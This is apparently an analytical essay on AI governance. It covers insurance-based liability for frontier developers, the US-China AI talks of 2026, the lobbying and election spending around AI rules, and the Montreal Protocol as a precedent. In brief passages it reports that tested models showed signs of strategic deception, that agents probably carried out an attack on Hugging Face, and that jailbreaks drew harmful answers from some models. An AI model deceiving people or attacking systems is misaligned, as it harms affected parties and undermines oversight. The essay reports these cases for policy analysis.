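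The insurers' pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge where it finds problems. Trout reports that its ratings broadly agree with those of the government regulator. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government study at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. In 1992 a review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

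Congress also gave each operator a stake in the others' safety. Under a 1975 amendment, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, now up to about $160 million per reactor. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. It grades each plant, and the chief executives hear the grades in front of their peers. The utilities also own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacing lost power. The insurer requires INPO membership and charges higher premiums for plants with worse grades.

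These bodies made plants safer but did not limit how many the industry built. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, mainly because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Existing plants ran at less than 60 per cent of capacity around 1980 and at about 90 per cent from the early 2000s, partly because they were better run. INPO could help to keep a badly run plant closed. In 1987 the regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. The next year INPO criticised the utility's management, and the company's two top executives left. The aim throughout was to get the plant running again, and it reopened in 1989.

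The World Association of Nuclear Operators extended this kind of inspection across the Cold War. Operators from both blocs founded it in Moscow in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and teams of engineers from one country began to review plants in another. American, Russian and Chinese operators all still belong to it. They accept foreign inspectors because the reports stay confidential and don't affect anyone's right to build. China connected its first power reactor to the grid in 1991 and now has more than fifty. AI companies in rival states could copy the arrangement for security failures and escaped agents, which would be valuable safety cooperation. But in more than thirty-five years, the nuclear operators have not wanted to extend it to limits on construction.

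Governments have also shared the cost of accidents across borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the layers of cover under the Paris Convention, a mainly European treaty on nuclear liability. Private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country concerned at least €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million. The scheme compensates victims but does not limit the number of reactors. According to the study, a similar system for AI would probably lead to disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind should have.

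Terrorism insurance followed the same course as nuclear insurance. Before September 2001, American insurers included it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised prices. The premium for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold relative to its cover. Construction projects stalled, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share future losses so that insurers would sell the cover again. In both cases the insurers' refusal had a real effect, and the government used public money to end it. Some industry officials have already asked for a similar government backstop for AI.

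### Proposals for AI liability

Trout's main proposal is to insure AI in the way the nuclear industry is insured. Only the few frontier AI companies would have to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes, including those that ordinary policies exclude, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or help with biological weapons. Commercial insurers would probably refuse to offer the $2 billion or more of cover that each company would need, so the government would encourage the companies to form a mutual insurer. If they did not, the government would make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly. Either way, there would be a single specialised insurer, with engineers on loan from the companies and enough money at stake to study the danger before an accident.

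The insurer in this scheme could in principle halt a company by refusing to cover it. Trout does not want that, and calls a complete stop to AI development for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory". An insurer that belongs to the AI companies would be even less inclined to use this power. It would have reasons to make members share safety research and fix known faults, and perhaps to punish a reckless member whose accident the others would have to pay for. It would have no obvious reason to slow down all its members unless they had already agreed to slow down and wanted someone to enforce the agreement.

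Other scholars would change liability itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also contributed to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, wants courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. Suppose the conduct behind the 1-in-1,000 catastrophe also carries a 1-in-10 chance each year of a minor accident that exposes it. Extra damages of $1 billion after each minor accident would cost the company $100 million a year on average, equal to the expected annual cost of the catastrophe. The company would pay while it still had the money, and no insurer would need to cover $100 billion. However, a jury would have the difficult task of putting a figure on a disaster that did not happen. Benjamin Gil Friedman has proposed making frontier companies pay for one another's excess damage, much as the reactor operators do. That would give each company a financial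 reason to object when a rival races.

Every version that relies on insurers faces a lack of past losses. Insurers price car insurance using data from millions of past crashes, but there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. Small claims are accumulating. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, but these concern matters such as false answers and biased decisions, which are little help in estimating the risk of a runaway agent. The nuclear insurers did well with almost no accidents to learn from, and Trout argues that insurers generally cope with known dangers but fail with those nobody has imagined, such as the effect of pandemic lockdowns on business insurance.

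AI, however, changes much faster than reactors do. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, an agent could handle tasks eight times as long at the end of a one-year policy as at the start. They suggest that insurers base prices on tests of the current model, as cyber insurers do when they hire people to try to break into a customer's systems. Insurers would then rely on the same kind of tests that safety institutes run, with the same weaknesses.

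Losses that hit everyone at once are harder to insure, because better information does not solve the problem. American property and casualty insurers hold about $1.1 trillion in capital to back all their policies, including those for houses, cars and hurricanes. Trout and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI catastrophe does about $100 billion of direct damage, insurers withdraw cover as they did in 2001, and the economy loses several trillion dollars. They conclude that the most extreme risks will need special institutions, such as a mutual insurer for developers, bonds whose investors lose their money if a disaster occurs, and government backstops.

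The largest companies can avoid outside insurers. Google and Microsoft own captives, insurance companies that cover only their parent, and a captive would satisfy a loosely written insurance requirement without questioning anything the parent does. Trout would therefore bar captives that insure nobody else. The companies would object that they have more money than the insurers do, which is true of Google, Microsoft and perhaps now Anthropic. Ordinary liability already gives companies that rich a reason to be careful about damages up to their own value, so compulsory insurance would help mainly by having an outsider examine them.

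Moral hazard depends on the size of the cover. A $2 billion policy would hardly make a trillion-dollar company careless, but a free government backstop for losses above that might. Incentives also depend on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a company is liable only if it took too little care, which courts usually judge by the industry's normal practice. An insurer that covers the whole industry then gains by keeping that standard low. Strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm however careful it was, removes that incentive, and Trout prefers it for catastrophes. It would also make a company pay for harm from risks that no precaution removes, so it is the rule most likely to make a developer decide against building something.

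### Whether reinsurers have a hold over Chinese developers

Munich Re and Swiss Re have held licences in China since the early 2000s, so unlike most of the other groups, they operate in both rival states. In a survey of businesses by the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, demand for AI insurance was strongest in the United States and China. But there is little sign that Western reinsurers carry much of the AI risk of companies such as DeepSeek or Z.ai, or that these companies need them for anything Chinese insurers could not provide.

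Western insurers could instead put pressure on Chinese developers' customers. They might refuse to cover a European bank that used a particular Chinese model, or charge it more. This could reduce sales, but several leading Chinese models are free to download, so their developers may earn nothing from the bank. It would also not affect models trained for use in China.

Russia's response to Western limits on its oil trade shows how a rival power can get around insurance restrictions. In December 2022 the G7 countries and the European Union barred their insurers from covering tankers that carried Russian oil sold above $60 a barrel. A group of mutual insurers centred on London covers about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going shipping, but Russia assembled a fleet of old tankers, insured many of them with Russian companies, and kept selling oil to India and China. The Chinese government controls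 several large insurers and a reinsurer, China Re, and could cover its own AI developers in the same way.

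## Who can reach decision-makers in Washington and Beijing

Foreign insurers have little influence over Chinese developers, so a limit that binds those developers has to come from Beijing. Washington is unlikely to accept a limit on American developers unless Chinese developers are bound too. Britain's AI Security Institute put the best freely downloadable Chinese models four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, and Amodei wants companies to wait up to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successors. If a 90-day wait set companies back by the full 90 days and Chinese companies did not also wait, it would use up between 43 and 75 per cent of that lead. Opponents in Congress would quickly point this out.

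Officials in Beijing may object for a different reason, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote about the coming talks for the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. He thinks they may see a proposed deal as a covert way to contain China's rise. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity before it will discuss limits. Supporters of restraint therefore need people who can get a hearing in each capital, and those people have to persuade both governments at about the same time.

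### Advisers close to the Chinese state

Advice to China's leaders is mostly given in private. Researchers at universities and state institutes write internal memos, and a senior official's note in the margin can prompt a ministry to act. The Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership of about two dozen people, also invites scholars to lecture it. Foreigners seldom see the memos, so they judge influence by who holds which position and by whether official documents later include what researchers asked for.

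The main Chinese counterpart to the foreign safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. People from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence founded it in February 2025, the week of the Paris AI summit. Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, in a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, describe it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. This loose form means the government doesn't have to choose one institution over the others. Unlike the British and American institutes, the association did not appear to be set up to test models. Its leaders, who include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, credibly claim official support, although its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

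An association that advises the government could privately recommend a limit. But its members include two research bodies with direct government ties, and it represents China abroad, so it is unlikely to publicly call for anything the government has not approved. Foreigners can expect it to convey official positions more often than it proposes new ones.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institution, tests AI models for risks. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, reports that in July 2025 the Laboratory evaluated 18 large language models in seven areas of risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several would deceive strategically, according to the article. The Laboratory's own summary was more guarded. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and put no model in the red. Findings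 like these could create demand for limits, because they would give Chinese officials domestic evidence instead of an American warning. But the Laboratory also develops models, so a limit might stop some of its own work.

Concordia AI is freer to propose ideas but has less official weight. Brian Tse, a former affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), founded it as a social enterprise registered in Beijing. It has written reports with the Carnegie Endowment and hosted the safety forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024 and 2025. Hosting gave it some influence over the discussion at an event the leadership takes seriously. Xi Jinping gave the conference's keynote speech in July 2026, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech. Concordia needs official goodwill to keep such a role, so it can raise the question of limits there but would take a risk by campaigning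 for them.

Individual scholars may have better access than any of these organisations, and Evangelista found that one trusted adviser could move policy in Moscow. But the scholars disagree about restraint. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist turned investor, argued in Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026) that more effort should go into testing models than into extending their capabilities. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, has the best-documented access to the leadership of these Chinese scientists, and he opposes a slowdown. He lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018 and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*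 (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he told a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, "Development is paramount."

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their own models for weaknesses and be more open about what the models can do. The commitments set no level of risk at which a company would stop development, so they are safety cooperation rather than restraint. They are also weak evidence of what the companies would ask for themselves, because they were drawn up by an industry alliance with ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, one of the two state-linked bodies in the safety association.

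Practice has lagged behind these promises. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* cites US government tests in which common methods of bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. The testers are not neutral judges of a rival's models, but the gap is large.

In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li, a recent graduate who has held research posts at several Shanghai institutes, describes two ways foreign researchers can interpret these bodies' closeness to the state. That closeness gives Chinese researchers more direct influence on policy at home than their Western counterparts have, but it also leaves a foreign co-author wondering whether a Chinese colleague is giving an independent analysis or an official message.

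The order of events somewhat supports the first view. Chinese scientists signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. In September 2025 the authorities updated their AI safety framework, which warns that AI could make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons easier to develop and could replicate itself beyond human control. These warnings overlap with much of the red lines, but they forbid nothing, and officials could have drawn them from foreign literature. A Chinese safety body openly requesting a limit that the government had already refused would be better evidence of independence, but no such request is publicly known.

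### Two circles of experts in Washington

The longest-running unofficial channel on AI between the two countries is a dialogue between Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It began in October 2019, and Li counts twelve rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of president. Two private foundations pay for it, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget. Its main product is a glossary, first published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026, that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side.

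Li argues that such work seldom affects American policy because the researchers who join these dialogues and the people who brief Congress live in "largely separate professional worlds". Philanthropists who care about AI safety pay for the dialogues. The think tanks that dominate the policy debate get their money from government contracts and donors close to the defence industry, and they concentrate on keeping the United States ahead. For example, nothing feeds the glossary's definitions into NIST's work on standards.

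Li cites no source for the claim about separate worlds, and the backgrounds of the people involved support only part of it. The essay's sources on the Brookings dialogue include an article by Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl. Hass worked on China in Barack Obama's National Security Council, and Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon under Joe Biden, in the post Elbridge Colby now holds. Both served Democratic presidents and a Republican is now in office, so the gap may depend on which party governs as much as on profession.

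The careers Li lists fit the claim of separation better. Five people who passed through GovAI went on to Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Britain's safety institute, a Washington think tank, Concordia AI and the organisation that convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety. None took a post in the American government. But Li also writes that the scientists in those dialogues are the same people who advise their governments, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Li's description is probably truer of the Chinese participants.

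Safety researchers also have to persuade former diplomats. Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China and six people active in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. They rated twelve possible subjects for government talks from 1 to 5, once for the chance of meaningful progress and once for how much the subject mattered to reducing serious risks. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The people from the unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every subject and thought the subjects more urgent.

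The poll cannot show which group is right, because it had only thirteen respondents, all from Kimmel's own contacts or referrals. The former officials can point to past failures in US-China cooperation. China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary tried a telephone link meant for such moments, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. A 2015 agreement against stealing trade secrets by hacking soon broke down because neither side trusted the other to judge its intent.

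When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the top subjects were AI's potential to help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from terrorists and other non-state groups; and nuclear risk. None of these would limit how fast a company develops AI in general, though controls on biological knowledge could restrict what a model can do. Kimmel is sceptical of bolder schemes such as Plan A, which envisages a pause in AI training by 2029.

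Congress is the easier part of Washington to reach. Within days of Alexandr Wang's essay in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, VOA reports. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, not Congress, leads the American side of the talks with Beijing, and his department usually deals with China on trade and finance. Researchers whose contacts are at NIST or in Congress therefore also need contacts at the Treasury.

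### The official talks

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* says the talks failed because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. Trump and Xi agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A commentary from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai predicted no quick breakthrough but described the meeting as valuable for its shared understanding of "bottom lines".

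Trade negotiators then took over, with Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussing AI during economic talks in New York on 20 September (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Before the leaders met again in Washington later that week, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

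The White House announced the results on 25 September. The two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ slightly. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses AI, and the next exchange is due by November in the American text but in November in the Chinese one.

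Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what one side would have to tell the other. The attack on Hugging Face shows why this matters. OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, so the American government could not have warned Beijing promptly unless companies had to report their suspicions. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, immediately wrote that the new dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which is close to a promise to prevent spillover.

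Bessent gave the fullest account of the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in control of the technology, and to warn each other directly about serious incidents. The reported passages contain no proposal to slow development or cap the size of training runs, and Bessent assumed that competition would continue.

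Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers, to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they are barred from buying. This was a real limit on capability, but Washington imposed it only on China. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the move probably strengthened the view in Beijing that the limits Americans talk about are meant for China.

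Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to the official Chinese account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. That account does not mention military decisions. VOA reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks.

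The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published by Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. By late November neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even a precise agreement would cover only how armies use AI, leaving companies free to build more capable models. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

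The armed forces have their own channels, where officers could work out the details. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists a working group on crisis communications, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and one on encounters at sea, which met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. A memorandum on preventing accidents is moving slowly because American officials disagree among themselves. The AI dialogue has made less visible progress. Kanchwala writes that Bessent and He do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear at the start of December.

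### Influence or resemblance

Unofficial dialogues and scholars had already proposed something like each item on the governments' list. Each item also has another plausible source.

| Item in 2026 | Earlier unofficial proposal | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | The International Dialogues' call in Venice in 2024 for states to agree on how to respond to AI emergencies | Cold War hotlines, and the attack on Hugging Face in July |
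| Exchange of testing practice | *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, April 2026, and Bucknall and colleagues in 2025 | Joint tests by the American and British institutes from 2024 |
| Human control of major military decisions | A forum in Hong Kong in November 2025, where Chinese and American experts favoured limits on military AI | American policy on nuclear weapons since 2022, and the understanding between Biden and Xi in 2024 |

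The match is closest for testing. The April article advised the two countries to share methods for running tests but keep the specific tactics and results to themselves, and Bessent also spoke of exchanging best practice. But that phrase is common in diplomacy, and he did not mention the article. The military item has the longest official history. In 2022 the Pentagon's review of nuclear policy committed the United States to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control such decisions. Bessent's account extends that principle to a wider range of operations. The Star's *Why US should adopt 'Chinese approach' in AI* (2025) names a researcher from the Tsinghua centre among the speakers in Hong Kong, but does not connect the forum to the leaders' later agreement.

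The published accounts of the talks do not credit an unofficial dialogue with any of the three items. Private influence may well exist, especially in China, where Fu Ying is a leading figure in both the safety association and the Tsinghua centre. But Moravcsik's question about European officials also applies here, which is whether a government would have made the same proposal anyway. For the incident channel, one probably would have, since the attack on Hugging Face had happened only two months before. The timing of the talks also suggests that the leaders brought them about. Earlier in 2026, Li had written that an official framework might not emerge under Trump and that research should prepare the ground until politics changed, which happened within a few months through meetings between Trump and Xi.

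Unofficial groups had also asked for red lines on capability, registration of large training runs and a power to halt dangerous ones. None of these requests appears in either government's published account of the dialogue. If the unofficial dialogues influenced the agenda at all, they did so only on proposals that would not slow either side down.

The reaction in China to American talk of pacing suggests that the harder requests would meet resistance there too. Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore hosted the forum where Gao spoke, according to a Xinhua report (谢, 2026, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*). Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, said at the forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. But he also wanted companies to be required to report incidents,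 and urged the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report.

Gao argued against limits with one exception: he would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. That overlaps with the Beijing red line on AI that improves itself, and partly with Amodei's proposed waiting period. It is the narrowest limit proposed, but Gao has a record of access in Beijing. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the session, said such rules are difficult to apply because developers may not know in advance when a model will cross a limit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026). They could adopt Gong's suggestion about incidents there without slowing any company, whereas Gao's exception would first need a test that both governments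 trusted.

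## Opposing interests and the coalitions that limits would need

Supporters of a binding American limit on AI would have to win a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Opponents need to stop it at only one of those points. They also have more money than most supporters of restraint, and some of them can talk to the president directly.

### Who would lose

A cap on training runs would quickly hurt chip makers by cutting demand for the chips that the largest runs need. Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks people exaggerate the risks of AI. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump joined Huang by phone at a conference in Los Angeles and called the warnings "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

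Investors and data-centre builders have spent money on the assumption that demand for computing will keep growing. If a limit arrived before a data centre had paid for itself, the owner would still owe money on it but might have nobody to rent the chips to. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that progressives in the House introduced a resolution in October opposing any bailout if the boom collapses. Investors can fund election campaigns, and builders can choose which states get construction jobs.

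Some limits would help companies that are behind, and others would hurt them. Amodei's waiting period would help them by holding back the leader. A ban on new training above a fixed size would hurt them if existing models stayed in use, because the leaders would keep models that nobody else could build. Companies that are behind can also defeat a voluntary limit by staying out of it, as the steel mills of northern Italy did.

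Advocates of open models have reason to oppose almost any limit, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The strictest proposals would stop much of their work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a US–China treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that training two open models already in wide use, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times that many operations, respectively. Open developers who saw such a ban coming could publish their strongest models before it took effect, and no government could recall them.

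Limits would deprive defence agencies of possible weapons and intelligence tools, and inspectors looking for hidden chips would want to enter their buildings. The agencies can ask for an exemption, and lawmakers often grant one. The EU's AI Act, for instance, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Some American officials want to speed up AI development rather than limit it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI that matches humans at most mental work (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

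### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's main fund had raised by September, according to federal records reported in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

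| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The success rates are weak evidence of what voters wanted, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory was the defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, although his allies at Public First spent nearly twice as much on the race. The victory also cost the network money, because Brockman dropped a plan to give it another $25 million after OpenAI's employees strongly objected. The employees had no vote on the donation, so their success suggests that staff can sometimes restrain the opponents of regulation even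 where they can't restrain development.

Both networks mostly avoided the general election, and by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races, according to an Intercept analysis of federal records relayed by HR NEWS. By then many voters disliked the industry. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned on unease about data centres and beat Republican incumbents. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

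These results don't show that voters support capability restraint. Voters rarely put AI among the issues that decide their choice, and a national swing to the Democrats helped elect many of the winners. The winners generally don't ask for limits either. Representative Valerie Foushee, one of the main beneficiaries of Public First's money, promises transparency, accountability and technical standards. Leading the Future did not reliably win agreement from the candidates it funded. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

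### What Trump and Beijing have said about slowing down

The day after Amodei's essay, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but named none. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He also thought winning would help with the risks. Later that month, after he and Xi agreed on an incident channel, he was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

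China's Foreign Ministry answered the same essay on 14 September. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served no one's interest. When a reporter asked him the next day to explain, he said, according to the Chinese news portal Sina, that faster progress made measures against loss of control more urgent. He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, published the day before. But he added that a few countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel.

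Guo's words leave more room for a slowdown than Trump's do. He objected to a plan that came from American companies and described China as the threat, but he did not say that China would refuse to slow down, and he treated loss of control as a real problem. However, Trump's officials reject global governance of AI, so the United States will not use the channel China prefers. Each government also cites the other as a reason to continue. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that Trump told Huang that critics of AI might be playing into China's hands, and that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not asked for a slowdown either.

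### The case against limits

Opponents can fairly argue that a delay would harm people who need the technology. Suppose that advanced AI would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year, and that a limit postponed them by one year. A million people would die as a result. With eight billion people alive, the limit would be expected to save more lives than that only if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. If a year's delay lowered it only to 9.9 per cent, the expected saving would be eight million lives, which would easily justify the delay.

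The calculation depends on how great the danger is and how much a delay would reduce it, and nobody can measure either. An opponent can accept that the danger is real and still think that a delay would not reduce it, or would make it worse by letting a less careful developer catch up.

This second possibility is the strongest objection to a limit that only one side keeps. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A rival could also sign a limit and cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built a vast programme to make them. Russia admitted this only in 1992.

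Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and that an American race could push it to start. They may be right, but they are judging China's intentions, which can change faster than an agreement can.

A third objection is that a limit on computing power may require governments to police ideas. Researchers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed cap on training becomes looser every year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. They concede that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse and gives up useful capabilities and the United States' technological lead, but they think a race would be worse. Someone who puts the danger at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10 could accept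 every step of their reasoning and still reject the treaty.

Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks argues that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down without asking anyone's permission, since they would face huge liability claims after a damaging cyberattack. In the two-firm game, this argument works only for a company whose expected loss is large enough to make it stop while its rival continues.

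### How the Montreal Protocol came about

Governments have once before gone from shared research to a binding limit on a profitable product within a few years. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, rose into the stratosphere and released chlorine. The chlorine destroyed ozone, they proposed, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, but by the end of the decade American regulators had banned CFCs in most aerosols, and Canada and Sweden had done much the same. Parson (1993), in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, explains that regulators saw spray cans as a frivolous use that people could easily give up.

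Further American rules stalled under Reagan. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group that later sent seismologists to Kazakhstan, sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to act, because the Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate substances that it could reasonably expect to damage the stratosphere. The settlement gave the agency until late 1987 to decide whether to regulate.

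In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share research on the ozone layer but set no limits. They also asked the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to restart talks on controls. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, at first led the industry's opposition to controls. Smith (1998) says it changed strategy in 1986, when it began to lobby for a binding international agreement and then for deeper cuts than negotiators had first planned. American negotiators wanted steep reductions, while the European Community, which had several large CFC producers, preferred a cap on factory capacity that would have let output grow.

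Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed UNEP, did much to close the gap. In April 1987 UNEP brought modellers together in Germany to compare their forecasts, which made it harder for governments to defend their positions by citing rival models. Tolba then met privately with the heads of the main delegations and wrote compromise texts for them. In September, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by the end of the 1990s.

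Two clauses dealt with the fear that others would not keep the limit. The treaty would bind nobody until at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. A government could therefore ratify early without the risk of restraining itself alone. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed outside. Outsiders lost those customers until they joined, so each new member increased the sales that the remaining outsiders lost.

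Scholars disagree about why this worked. Peter Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers, who gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and influenced the timing and strictness of the rules. Benedick (2005) gave a Senate committee a similar account but put more weight on diplomacy against long odds, which he had some reason to do as the chief American negotiator.

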